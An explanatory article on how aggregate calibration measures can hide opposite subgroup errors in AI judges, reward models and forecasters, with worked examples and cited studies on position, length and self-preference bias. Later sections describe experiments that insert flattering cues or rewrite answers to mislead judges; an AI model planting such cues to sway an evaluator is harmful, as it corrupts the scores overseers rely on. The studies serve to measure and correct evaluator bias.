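# How aggregate calibration can hide opposite subgroup errors in AI evaluators and forecasters

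## What calibration and average bias measure

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a system gives and how often the predicted events happen. If a weather service forecasts a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. Average bias is a cruder check on the same forecasts. It measures whether the probabilities were too high or too low on average over the whole year.

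Meteorologists used calibration to judge forecasts long before machine learning took it up. There are now so many versions that Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, abandoned an attempt to list all those in the literature. In the plain version used here, the outcome occurs in a fraction p of the cases given probability p. Calibration matters for AI because people now act on probabilities that AI systems produce. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, give the example of a score of 0.8 that controls whether an answer is accepted, reviewed or deferred. That use requires 0.8 to mean something close to 80%, which isn't necessary if the score only ranks answers.

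### Reward models, judges and forecasters

A reward model is trained on preference data to score responses, usually so that developers can use the scores to train another model or filter its responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers usually build one. They take a language model and add a small output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and a response. They then train it on pairs of responses in which a human has picked one, so that it scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one.

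The score has no unit, so a reward of 7.3 means nothing by itself. It becomes a probability only in a comparison. If d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B, the standard model (named after Bradley and Terry) puts the probability that a human prefers A at

1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, a lead of two gives 88%, and a deficit of one gives 27%. Adding a hundred points to every score changes none of these probabilities. They are checked against the human's choice, which is recorded as 1 if the human preferred A and 0 if B.

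An AI judge is a language model prompted to grade or compare outputs in place of a human rater. Researchers can get a probability from it by asking for a number, or by using the probability it assigns to the word "A" when it writes its verdict. Studies differ in which outcome they take this probability to predict. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats the judge's score as the probability that a human prefers the first answer, as with a reward model. Afrin and Shihab asked their judges for the probability that a single answer is correct, and checked the answers by fixed rules, such as matching the final number in a maths problem or running unit tests on code. People sometimes prefer a wrong answer, so a judge that is calibrated for one of these outcomes may not be calibrated for the other.

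An AI forecaster gives a probability that an event will happen, and the outcome is coded as 1 if the question resolves yes and 0 if it resolves no. The outcome doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but evaluators have to wait for it or use questions that have already resolved. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) used 3,000 yes-or-no questions drawn from more than 600,000 resolved markets on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events.

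The data from all three systems has the same form, a column of probabilities and a column of zeros and ones, so the same statistics apply to each.

### The figures, worked on ten predictions

Suppose an AI judge compares ten pairs of answers. The numbers are invented. The residual is the outcome minus the prediction.

| Pair | Predicted probability that the human prefers A | Outcome | Residual | Squared residual |
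|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.0100 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.0225 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1 | +0.70 | 0.4900 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0 | −0.35 | 0.1225 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.45 | 0.2025 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 1 | +0.45 | 0.2025 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 1 | +0.35 | 0.1225 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.5625 |
| 9 | 0.85 | 1 | +0.15 | 0.0225 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1 | +0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Mean | 0.51 | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.176 |

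A single residual carries little information. Even when 70% is exactly the right forecast, the residual is +0.30 seven times in ten and −0.70 the other three times. Residuals are useful only when averaged, and the simplest average is the average bias, which is the mean of all the residuals with their signs kept. Here it is −0.01, so the judge's predictions are one percentage point too high on average.

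Calibration needs a finer look, at each level of probability separately. Since few cases share exactly the same prediction, the usual practice is to pool them in confidence bands, meaning ranges of predicted probability. Five bands of equal width hold two of the ten pairs each:

| Confidence band | Mean prediction | Outcome rate | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 0.125 | 0.00 | 0.125 |
| 20–40% | 0.325 | 0.50 | 0.175 |
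| 40–60% | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.000 |
| 60–80% | 0.700 | 0.50 | 0.200 |
| 80–100% | 0.900 | 1.00 | 0.100 |

A reliability diagram plots this table, with the mean prediction on the horizontal axis and the outcome rate on the vertical axis. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mark bands where the predictions were too high.

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram as one number, the average absolute gap weighted by the number of cases in each band. Each band here holds a fifth of the cases, so the ECE is 0.2 × (0.125 + 0.175 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.12.

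Real judges produce similar tables. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) asked a judge for the probability that answer A beats answer B on 490 pairs. When the judge gave A a 60% to 80% chance, its average prediction was 69%, but A won 46% of the time. When it gave A a 20% to 40% chance, its average prediction was 29%, but A won 41% of the time. The predictions were too high in the first band and too low in the second, but the ECE doesn't show the direction of these errors because it takes absolute values.

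The ECE also depends on the choice of bands. For the ten pairs above, it is 0.12 with five bands, 0.06 with two bands split at 50%, and 0.28 with ten bands of equal width. A single band from 0 to 100% gives 0.01, the size of the average bias. Afrin and Shihab prove that calibration error can never be smaller than the absolute average bias, though it can be far larger.

*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes the choice of bands as a trade-off: wide bands give stable estimates but average real errors together, while narrow bands hold so few cases that chance starts to look like error. The 0.28 is mostly due to chance, since six of the occupied bands contain one case each. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) therefore distinguishes the true ECE, defined at each exact probability, from the estimate computed from bands. Published figures are estimates.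 *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), for instance, uses ten bands for its AI forecasters. The ten cases in the example are only enough to show the arithmetic. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019), a guide to medical risk models, cites a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve.

The last figure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, where lower is better. For the ten pairs it is 0.176. The Brier score is useful because average bias and ECE can both be zero even when a judge's predictions give no information about individual pairs. A judge that answered 50% every time would have zero on both, since half of the outcomes in the table are ones, but its Brier score would be 0.25. Pavlovic gives a similar example of a classifier that labels every picture "cat" with 70% confidence, on a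 set where seven in ten pictures are cats.

The Brier score penalizes such uninformative forecasts because it measures more than calibration. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* gives the standard decomposition of the score into three parts. The first is calibration, or whether the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. The second is whether the forecasts separate groups of cases with different outcome rates, and the third is how evenly the outcomes split. A forecaster can therefore score worse on sport than on politics just because the outcomes of the sports questions were more evenly split.

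A system can also have the opposite problem to the lazy judge, ranking cases usefully while its probabilities are far off. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, and its estimates averaged 61.7%. It solved nine, or 10.3%, so the average bias was −0.514. The predictions were too high in every band, so the ECE over those bands is also 0.514. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than answering 50% every time. Yet the model gave a randomly chosen solved problem a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time.

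### Two meanings of "overconfident"

The conjecture study calls its model overconfident, meaning that the model's probabilities were too high. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) use the word the same way in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, for a negative average residual. So do Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, but they subtract accuracy from confidence, which reverses the sign. They tested eleven language models that reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They report this as overconfidence of +9 points, which is an average residual of −0.09.

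Other papers use "overconfident" to describe predictions that are too close to 0 and 1. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* uses the word this way and calls predictions that are too high on average "overprediction". *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, also uses "overconfidence" to mean predictions too close to 0 and 1.

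Van Calster and colleagues measure the two errors separately, using the slope and intercept of a line fitted to predict the log-odds of the outcome from the log-odds of the prediction, log(p / (1 − p)). A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, and one above 1 that they are too moderate. With an intercept of zero and a slope of 0.63, cases forecast at 90% happen about 80% of the time, and cases forecast at 10% happen about 20% of the time. An intercept below zero means that the predictions are too high in general. A model can have both faults. When doctors in Innsbruck checked a heart disease model on 4,888 patients, it had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63.

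Part of the confusion comes from how researchers set up the data. Suppose a judge gives A a 90% chance in half of its comparisons and a 10% chance in the other half, while humans actually prefer A in 80% and 20% of them. As predictions of "the human prefers A", these are too extreme, but their average bias is zero. If each prediction is instead expressed as the judge's confidence in its own pick, the outcome becomes "the human agreed with the judge". Every prediction is then 90%, the judge is right 80% of the time, and the average bias is −0.10, even though the judge and the pairs haven't changed. Confidence in a system's own pick between two options never falls below 50%, so confidence that is too high is also too extreme.

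*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) checks its judges in this second way. *RewardUQ* instead enters each pair twice, once in each order, with the label flipped. This is sensible for drawing the diagram, but it matches every residual with one of equal size and opposite sign, so the average bias is exactly zero however bad the reward model is. The meaning of a reported bias therefore depends on which outcome was coded as 1.

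Over-prediction means predicting above the true rate of the outcome in the cases considered (a negative average residual), and under-prediction means predicting below it. Forecasts are too extreme when they are too close to 0% or 100%, and too timid when they are too close to 50%.

### Global recalibration and what it takes for granted

When the points on a reliability diagram stray from the diagonal, the usual fix is global recalibration, which uses labelled cases to fit a curve that converts each score, with no other input, into a better probability. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one fitted number, Platt scaling multiplies them by one fitted number and adds another, and isotonic regression fits a curve that never decreases. Global recalibration can work well as measured by ECE. *WildReward* (2026) fitted Platt scaling to a reward model's score differences on half of a benchmark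 and got an ECE below 3% on the other half.

The repair and the check both treat all cases with the same score as interchangeable, an assumption that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state explicitly. A legal question and a joke that both get 70% go into the same band and get the same correction.

A judge can pass every aggregate check, with an average bias of zero, an ECE of 0.02 and every point on the diagonal, and still be wrong about particular kinds of cases. Those figures describe the whole pool of cases tested, where errors in opposite directions can cancel. A stated 70% may therefore not be accurate for long answers, medical questions or answers written by the judge's own model family. The aggregate figures cannot show whether this happens in real evaluators and forecasters, or by how much.

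## How opposite errors cancel in an average

Every measure of calibration has to average signed errors, because single residuals are too noisy to use, and this average is zero whenever the positive and negative errors balance. The measures differ in which cases they average before taking the absolute value. The average bias uses the whole pool, so opposite errors anywhere in the pool cancel, while the ECE averages within each confidence band, so opposite errors cancel if they fall in the same band.

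### Across confidence bands

If w is the share of cases in a band, the two figures are

average bias = sum over bands of w × (outcome rate − mean prediction)

ECE = sum over bands of w × |outcome rate − mean prediction|

The too-extreme judge from the previous section, which forecasts 90% and 10%, has gaps of −0.10 and +0.10. Its average bias is zero, but its ECE is 0.10.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) describes the same cancellation in supermarket sales forecasts. The forecasts can be too high for fast-selling products and too low for slow-selling ones, and still have no bias across the whole shop. Even shuffling the forecasts among the products at random would not change the average bias, because the mean forecast stays the same.

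This cancellation is easy to catch, because both the reliability diagram and the ECE reveal it.

### Across subgroups inside one band

Suppose a judge gives each of 1,000 answers a 0.70 probability of being correct. Half of the answers are long and half are short. The judge overrates the long ones, of which 55% are correct, and underrates the short ones, of which 85% are correct.

| Answers | Number | Score | Correct | Outcome rate | Average residual |
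|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 500 | 0.70 | 275 | 0.55 | −0.15 |
| Short | 500 | 0.70 | 425 | 0.85 | +0.15 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.70 | 700 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

All the answers have the same score, so they fall into one band however narrow the bands are, and that band's gap is zero. The average bias and the ECE are also zero, and the reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal. Yet both subgroups are off by 0.15. Someone who accepts every answer with a score of 0.70 will expect 30% of them to be wrong, but will find that 45% of the long answers and 15% of the short ones are wrong.

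Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give a medical example in *Beyond calibration*. A calibrated model assigns a group of people a 60% risk of cancer, and 60% of them have it. But the group could consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which 20% do.

The subgroups don't have to be the same size. Their errors cancel if they sum to zero after each is multiplied by the number of cases in its subgroup, so a small error in a large subgroup can hide a large error in a small one. If 100 of the answers deserved 0.25 and the other 900 deserved 0.75, the errors would be −0.45 and +0.05, but the outcome rate would still be 0.70 and the ECE would still be zero.

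Opposite errors can mislead even when they don't cancel exactly. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built an artificial dataset of 10,000 points in three clusters. The true log-odds were one lower than the model's in the first cluster, equal to them in the second, and one higher in the third. The overall reliability diagram looked close to perfect, while the diagrams for the separate clusters showed large errors. At a score of 0.70, these shifts give true rates of about 0.46, 0.70 and 0.86. If the clusters were equally common at that score, the pooled rate would be 0.675, so the overall diagram would show a gap of only 0.025, even though the model would be off by 0.16 or more in two thirds of the cases.

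### The hidden error inside the Brier score

The Brier score squares each residual before averaging, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel. In the example, each of the 700 correct answers contributes 0.30² = 0.09 and each of the 300 wrong ones contributes 0.70² = 0.49, for an average of 0.21.

If the judge had given the long answers 0.55 and the short ones 0.85, the Brier score would have been 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 on the long answers and 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 on the short ones, or 0.1875 overall. The difference is 0.0225, which is 0.15 squared. This follows from a general rule. If a case has a true probability q and the prediction is p, the expected squared residual is

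q(1 − q) + (q − p)².

The first term is the noise that remains even when the prediction is right. The second is the squared error of the prediction, which is the same whether the prediction is too high or too low.

The Brier score gives only the sum of avoidable and unavoidable error. Whenever 1,000 answers all get 0.70 and 700 of them are correct, the score is 0.21, whatever the subgroups look like. If every answer really had a 70% chance of being correct, the judge is perfect and none of the 0.21 is avoidable. If some feature of the answers showed for certain which 700 were correct, all of it is avoidable. Perez-Lebel and colleagues make this point about a Brier score of 0.15, which could be the best any model can reach or could be almost entirely error. The standard decomposition into calibration, separation and evenness of outcomes can't distinguish these cases either, because when every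 answer gets the same score and there is no calibration error, it attributes the whole 0.21 to how evenly the outcomes split.

A different decomposition, which Perez-Lebel and colleagues take from work by Kull and Flach in 2015, does separate the hidden error from the noise:

expected Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

The calibration loss is the mean squared gap between each score and the outcome rate among all cases with that score. The grouping loss is the mean squared gap between that outcome rate and each case's true probability, q. The irreducible loss is the average of q(1 − q), which measures the noise in the outcomes. If length is the only feature that matters in the example, the three losses are 0, 0.0225 and 0.1875.

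The grouping loss is hard to measure because each case has only one outcome, which doesn't reveal the case's true probability. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore split the cases that share a score into subgroups, measure how far the subgroups' outcome rates spread, and subtract an estimate of the spread that chance alone would produce. They prove that the true spread between subgroups never exceeds the grouping loss, whichever features define the split. A split by length can therefore show that an error exists, but finding no difference doesn't rule one out, because a split by another feature might reveal it.

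In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models. In one test, they asked Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people. They measured its confidence by how consistent its answers were when they repeated a question. The overall calibration curve was close to the diagonal, but when they split the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for Indian and Chinese people.

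The estimated grouping loss in this test was only 0.0021, smaller than the calibration loss of 0.0134. This doesn't contradict the result for nationality, because the grouping loss weights each subgroup by its size, so a model can be badly wrong about a small subgroup while the total stays low. The estimate is also a lower bound, and it used subgroups found by an algorithm rather than grouping people by nationality.

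### Finer subgroups inside a subgroup

Errors can cancel inside a subgroup just as they do inside a band. Suppose someone corrects the judge so that it scores long answers at 0.55 and short ones at 0.85, and it is now calibrated overall and within each length group. But suppose half of the long answers are code, of which 35% are correct, and the other half are prose, of which 75% are correct. The score of 0.55 is then 0.20 too high for the code and 0.20 too low for the prose.

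The estimate of the original judge's grouping loss therefore rises from 0.0225 to 0.0425, and the estimate of its irreducible loss falls from 0.1875 to 0.1675, because part of what looked like noise was a second hidden error. How much of a Brier score counts as noise depends on which features the analysis includes. A finished answer to a maths problem is already right or wrong, so a judge that could check every step would face almost no noise. Judging human preferences involves more noise because two people can disagree about the same pair of answers.

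Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found a case of this in real data. They had the language model Qwen3-8B answer exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. They built a predictor of whether each answer was correct, then adjusted it to try to make it calibrated within each of 39 topics. Among the computer-security answers that the predictor gave a 70% to 80% chance of being correct, the mean prediction was 76.1% and 74.7% were correct. The researchers then split these answers by whether the model's written reasoning had seriously considered more than one answer.

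| Reasoning | Answers | Mean prediction | Correct | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considered several plausible answers | 34 | 75.6% | 50.0% | −25.6 points |
| Did not | 53 | 76.4% | 90.6% | +14.2 points |
| All | 87 | 76.1% | 74.7% | −1.4 points |

(Fedorova and colleagues give the 53, and their percentages imply the 34.)

A confidence band can produce a false split like this, because answers at 71% should be correct less often than answers at 79%, and one subgroup may have more of the higher scores. The effect is usually small: Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that for a calibrated model and ten equal bands, it adds at most 0.0025 to the grouping loss. Here the mean predictions differ by less than one point and the accuracies by about forty, so the band can't explain the split. But the sample is small, and the researchers chose this cell to illustrate their argument, so the exact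 size of the errors is uncertain.

The code answers could be split again by programming language, and each language by type of task. Derr and colleagues describe the limit of this splitting, where calibration has to hold for every individual case and the only predictor that passes is the one that gives each case its true probability. Nobody can verify that from one outcome per case. So in practice, a claim that a judge is calibrated always applies to a particular collection of subgroups.

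### Why global recalibration leaves the error in place

In the running example, long and short answers both have a score of 0.70, so a global recalibration maps them to the same number, g. The errors become 0.55 − g on the long answers and 0.85 − g on the short ones, and these differ by 0.30 for any value of g.

The mean squared error against the true rates is 0.0225 + (g − 0.70)², which is lowest at g = 0.70, the judge's existing value. Setting g to 0.55 would eliminate the error on the long answers, but it would put the short ones off by 0.30 and double the mean squared error to 0.045. A recalibration method that fits a curve to these 1,000 answers would therefore leave g at 0.70.

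Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that any correction based on the score alone never reduces the grouping loss. The loss stays the same if the correction keeps different scores different, as Platt and temperature scaling normally do. Isotonic regression can increase the loss, because the flat steps in its fitted curve can merge different scores. For example, suppose a judge is exactly right when it gives some answers 0.60 and an equal number 0.80. A correction that maps both scores to 0.70 creates a hidden error of 0.10 in each group.

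Measurements on real models agree with the theory, at least roughly. Chen and colleagues asked LLaMA-7B, another small model from 2023, who had composed various pieces of music. They compared ordinary isotonic regression with a version that fitted a separate isotonic curve in each of eight subgroups:

| LLaMA-7B on composers | Calibration loss | Estimated grouping loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
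| Before correction | 0.256 | 0.047 | 0.587 |
| One isotonic curve for all | 0.002 | 0.088 | 0.339 |
| A separate curve per subgroup | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.271 |

The single curve removed almost all of the calibration loss, so the problem would have looked solved on a reliability diagram, but the estimated grouping loss nearly doubled. The size of that increase is doubtful because the estimates are imprecise. For several other models and questions that Chen and colleagues tested, the estimate fell slightly after global recalibration, even though global recalibration can't reduce the true grouping loss.

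The same pattern appears in image classifiers. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 of them on pictures of familiar objects in unfamiliar forms, such as paintings, toys, tattoos and origami. For a model called ConvNeXt Tiny, isotonic regression reduced the calibration loss from 0.017 to 0.000, but the estimated grouping loss, which reflects the errors hidden by averaging, went from 0.036 to 0.039. The classifiers showed little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs like those in their training data. A text classifier showed the same contrast between topics it had been trained on and new ones.

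Global recalibration can still be well worth doing. On MMLU, Fedorova and colleagues started with a Brier score of 0.233. A global correction reduced it to 0.137, and corrections by topic and type of reasoning reduced it further to 0.112, so the global correction achieved about four fifths of the total improvement. The remaining errors were the kind that cancel in an average. Among answers with an initial confidence of 90% to 100%, the globally corrected confidence was too high where the model's reasoning had expressed uncertainty and too low where it hadn't. This pattern appeared in all six topics the researchers plotted.

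### A false version of the effect

Splitting cases by their outcome always produces opposite errors, even when the predictor is perfect. The original judge gives every answer 0.70. If we separate the correct answers from the wrong ones, the 700 correct answers have an average residual of +0.30 and the 300 wrong ones have −0.70, and the two cancel over the whole pool. The split makes the judge appear to underrate correct answers and overrate wrong ones.

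The same split can be applied to a judge that gives long answers a probability of 0.55 and short ones 0.85, assuming these are the true probabilities. Its mean prediction is 0.732 on the correct answers and 0.625 on the wrong ones, so its average residuals are +0.268 and −0.625. The split makes this judge look badly miscalibrated in both directions, even though its probabilities are correct.

Predictions lie between 0 and 1, so the residual is never negative when the outcome is 1 and never positive when the outcome is 0. Only a forecaster that was certain and right every time would avoid this pattern. Tichy derives the general result from Bayes' rule. For yes-or-no outcomes, it implies that a perfectly calibrated forecaster's mean prediction among cases where the event happened is the mean of p² divided by the mean of p. In the example, that is 0.5125 / 0.70 = 0.732.

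His own example is sales figures, where the mistake is tempting because it seems natural to compare forecasts with the products that sold well. If a product sold nothing on a given day, any forecast above zero was too high. A small dealer that sold ten luxury cars in a day probably sold more than forecast, while a supermarket that sold ten bottles of orange juice probably sold fewer.

The mistake can also make a bad forecaster look better than a good one. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 observations and compared an ideal forecaster with one that added 2.5 to every ideal forecast. Over all the observations, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the ideal forecaster and 6.96 for the exaggerating one. On roughly the largest 5% of observations, the exaggerating forecaster had the lower error, 1.61 against the ideal forecaster's 2.12. Checking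 forecasts only after disasters therefore favors people who always predict them.

Both papers recommend sorting cases by the prediction, as a reliability diagram does. Subgroups are safe to add if they are based on features known before the outcome, such as length, topic or source model. Some groupings look harmless but depend on the outcome, such as "questions the model got wrong", "pairs where the human disagreed with the judge" and "elections that ended in an upset". A difficulty rating based on how often the model under test failed each question has the same problem.

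The computer-security split passes this test because Fedorova and colleagues sorted the answers with a second language model that was given only the text of the reasoning, without the reference answer or any indication of whether the answer was correct.

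## Opposite errors in AI judges and reward models

The best-known biases of AI judges are preferences for answers in one position, longer answers, and answers from the judge's own model family. Each bias favors one answer in a pair over the other, so it causes errors in both directions. For example, a judge that overrates longer answers overestimates the probability that answer A is better when A is longer and underestimates it when B is longer.

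For a reward model, the two errors are equal and opposite on the log-odds scale. Suppose a model adds 0.5 points to whichever answer is longer. The score difference d is 0.5 too high when A is longer and 0.5 too low when B is longer. If humans would be evenly split between the two answers, the model predicts a 62% or 38% chance that they prefer A, instead of 50%. If the evaluators label the answers A and B at random, A is longer in about half of the pairs and the average bias is close to zero.

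The reliability diagram can also hide the two errors. If pairs with a longer A and pairs with a longer B are about equally common within a confidence band, the errors largely cancel there.

### Position

Position bias is the easiest to isolate, because evaluators can show a judge the same two answers in the opposite order. When *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI judges, did this, its judges on average picked whichever answer came first in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second in 4.2%. They kept the same verdict in only 64.8%.

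Other judges lean the other way. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three judges compare summaries in both orders, and all three favored the second position, though to very different degrees:

| Judge | Comparisons where the order mattered | Chose the first position both times | Chose the second position both times | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
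| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

Even a single judge may be biased in different directions on different material. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which chance could easily explain, so its overall position bias looks small. But for both judges, tests on individual questions found a significant preference for the first or second answer on 24 of the 29. For GPT-4.1-mini, these preferences must have largely cancelled out. The tests show position bias only if the answers swapped places between runs. If the order was fixed, a judge that always picked the better answer would give the same result.

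Better judges have less of this bias. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead them. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, reversed 32.0% of its verdicts when the order changed, while four releases of the much stronger MiniMax model reversed between 11.7% and 14.7%. The highest of those four rates came from the latest release, M2.7. Accuracy and reversals had a correlation of −0.957, but across only two model families and one dataset. The reversal rates don't record which position won, so they don't show whether a judge favored the first or second position.

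*Tampered ML* (2026) suggests that reversals are often not harmless tie-breaks between answers of about equal quality. It planted flaws in machine-learning research designs and asked judges to choose between the original and the flawed version in both orders. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes chose the original in one order and the flawed version in the other. In 92.0% of those cases, its explanation for choosing the original identified the planted flaw, according to another model that graded the explanations.

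### Length

*PRIMEAPE* gives a signed length error because it compares judges with humans on the same pairs. The judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and the humans 60.2%, so the judges over-predicted the longer answer by 4.7 points and under-predicted the shorter one by the same amount. Ten of the twelve judges erred in this direction. Humans also tend to prefer longer answers, so a judge that chose them 60.2% of the time would have no length error on average.

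The error can also have the opposite sign. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026), open models graded 24,728 school essays on a scale of 1 to 6. With the full rubric in its prompt, the best model, Llama-3.1-70B, scored essays on average only 0.05 points lower than humans did. But essay length correlated at 0.71 with the human scores and only 0.47 with the model's.

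Those figures and the spread of the scores allow a rough estimate of the hidden error. Essays one standard deviation above the average length (about 510 words) would get scores about 0.34 too low, and essays one standard deviation below it (about 215 words) would get scores about 0.24 too high. This assumes that the relationships are linear and that the correlation applies to the same prompt. Kucia and colleagues suspect that the human graders confused length with quality, in which case the model's scores could be the better ones.

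### The judge's own model family

In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), human raters and a language model both rated feedback from teaching assistants and feedback from a language model. The AI judge rated the assistants' feedback lower than the humans did and the model's feedback higher. In a test set with the right mix of the two sources, these opposite errors would cancel out and the average bias would be zero.

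In *PRIMEAPE*'s pairwise comparisons, judges favored the related model in nine of the twelve combinations of judge and related model, by 5.2 to 11.0 points. The largest effect was GPT-5's preference for answers from GPT-4. Randomly labelling the answers A and B brings the average bias to zero here too, because the related model's answer is A in half the pairs and B in the rest. It does not remove the bias from a leaderboard, because the related model gains in every pair.

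AI judges can be biased for or against their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight favored their own answers, nine disfavored them, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat favored its own answers most, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavored its own most. An average over all 20 judges would hide most of these opposing biases.

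Some evaluators average several judges' scores in the hope that their errors will cancel. This can work for self-preference, where the direction of the bias differs between judges, but it works less well for length, where most judges are biased in the same direction. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) argues that judges share influences such as a preference for verbosity, so averaging helps little and can even amplify their shared errors.

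### Whether the feature itself moved the score

The word "bias" has two meanings in these studies. A distributional error means that the scores are wrong on average within a subgroup, such as answers from the judge's own model family. To measure it, researchers need to compare the scores with human choices or correct answers. A causal effect means that a particular feature of an answer changed its score. To measure that, researchers need an experiment that changes only that feature.

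A judge can overrate its own model's answers even when their authorship doesn't affect its scores. On hard questions, it may accept its own model's wrong answers because it makes the same mistake when judging as it did when answering, but it might have accepted another model's wrong answers just as easily. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge picks its own inferior answer with how often it picks a similarly inferior one from a model of about the same ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

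*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, separates a judge's bias from answer quality by holding the answer fixed. It takes the average rank that outside judges give an answer and subtracts the rank given by the model that wrote it. Quality cancels out because both ranks are for the same answer. A simpler statistic, how often a judge ranks its own model's answer above a competitor's, mixes quality with bias, because the best model would win most comparisons even with fair judges. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) never lets a judge score its own output, so any remaining preference is for other models in its family.

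A causal effect can also occur without a distributional error. If longer answers are better, a judge that raises its score for length by the right amount is calibrated on both long and short answers. But if a change to an answer doesn't affect its quality, a change in its score implies an error, because equally good answers should get the same score, though the experiment can't show which score was wrong. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applies a standard of this kind to reward models on maths problems. Their scores may vary with length, but verbosity alone should not make a wrong answer score higher than a right one.

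In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated the causal effects of surface cues by adding them to answers from nine benchmarks without changing the content. They recorded how the scores moved on a ten-point scale. For the judge Llama-3.1-8B, a note that the answer "has been carefully revised" raised the score by 0.78 on average. A note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful was also expected to raise the score, but lowered it by 0.46. The average change across all seven flattering cues was only +0.07.

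The effect of a single cue also varied by subject. Adding an academic citation raised scores by 0.21 on medical research questions and lowered them by 0.16 on a test of social reasoning. Both shifts are small, and differences under about 0.15 could be chance, but the gap between the two is 0.37.

### Twelve biases on one benchmark

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports causal experiments on twelve biases, using a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench. The researchers started with pairs of answers that humans had compared. For seven stylistic biases, including length, formatting and confident tone, a language model rewrote both answers so that the worse one had the attractive feature and the better one lacked it. For the other biases, the researchers changed the order of the answers, added a misleading remark, or put a statement of the author's gender or race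 in front of the better answer. A second model checked the rewritten pairs and discarded those where the better answer no longer seemed better.

This left 4,504 pairs for testing 18 judges, seven of them reward models. The main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Accuracy before the changes | Reversed by length | Reversed by position | Reversed over all biases |
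|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 11.2% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 30.5% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 41.2% | 45.8% | 22.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | – | 11.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1% | 38.2% | – | 23.3% |

The last two are reward models, which score each answer separately and so have no position bias. Their accuracies are almost identical, but the second is about twice as easy to mislead.

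The benchmark always gives the worse answer the feature that judges are biased toward, so these percentages cover only cases where a bias lowers accuracy. When the better answer has that feature, the same bias raises accuracy. In the position test, Qwen3-8B was right 86.4% of the time when the better answer came first. When the answers were swapped, 45.8% of those correct verdicts became wrong, so its accuracy in that order was between about 47% and 60%. A judge with no position bias would be about equally accurate in both orders. If the order were random, Qwen3-8B's measured accuracy would be around 70%, which would hide the difference.

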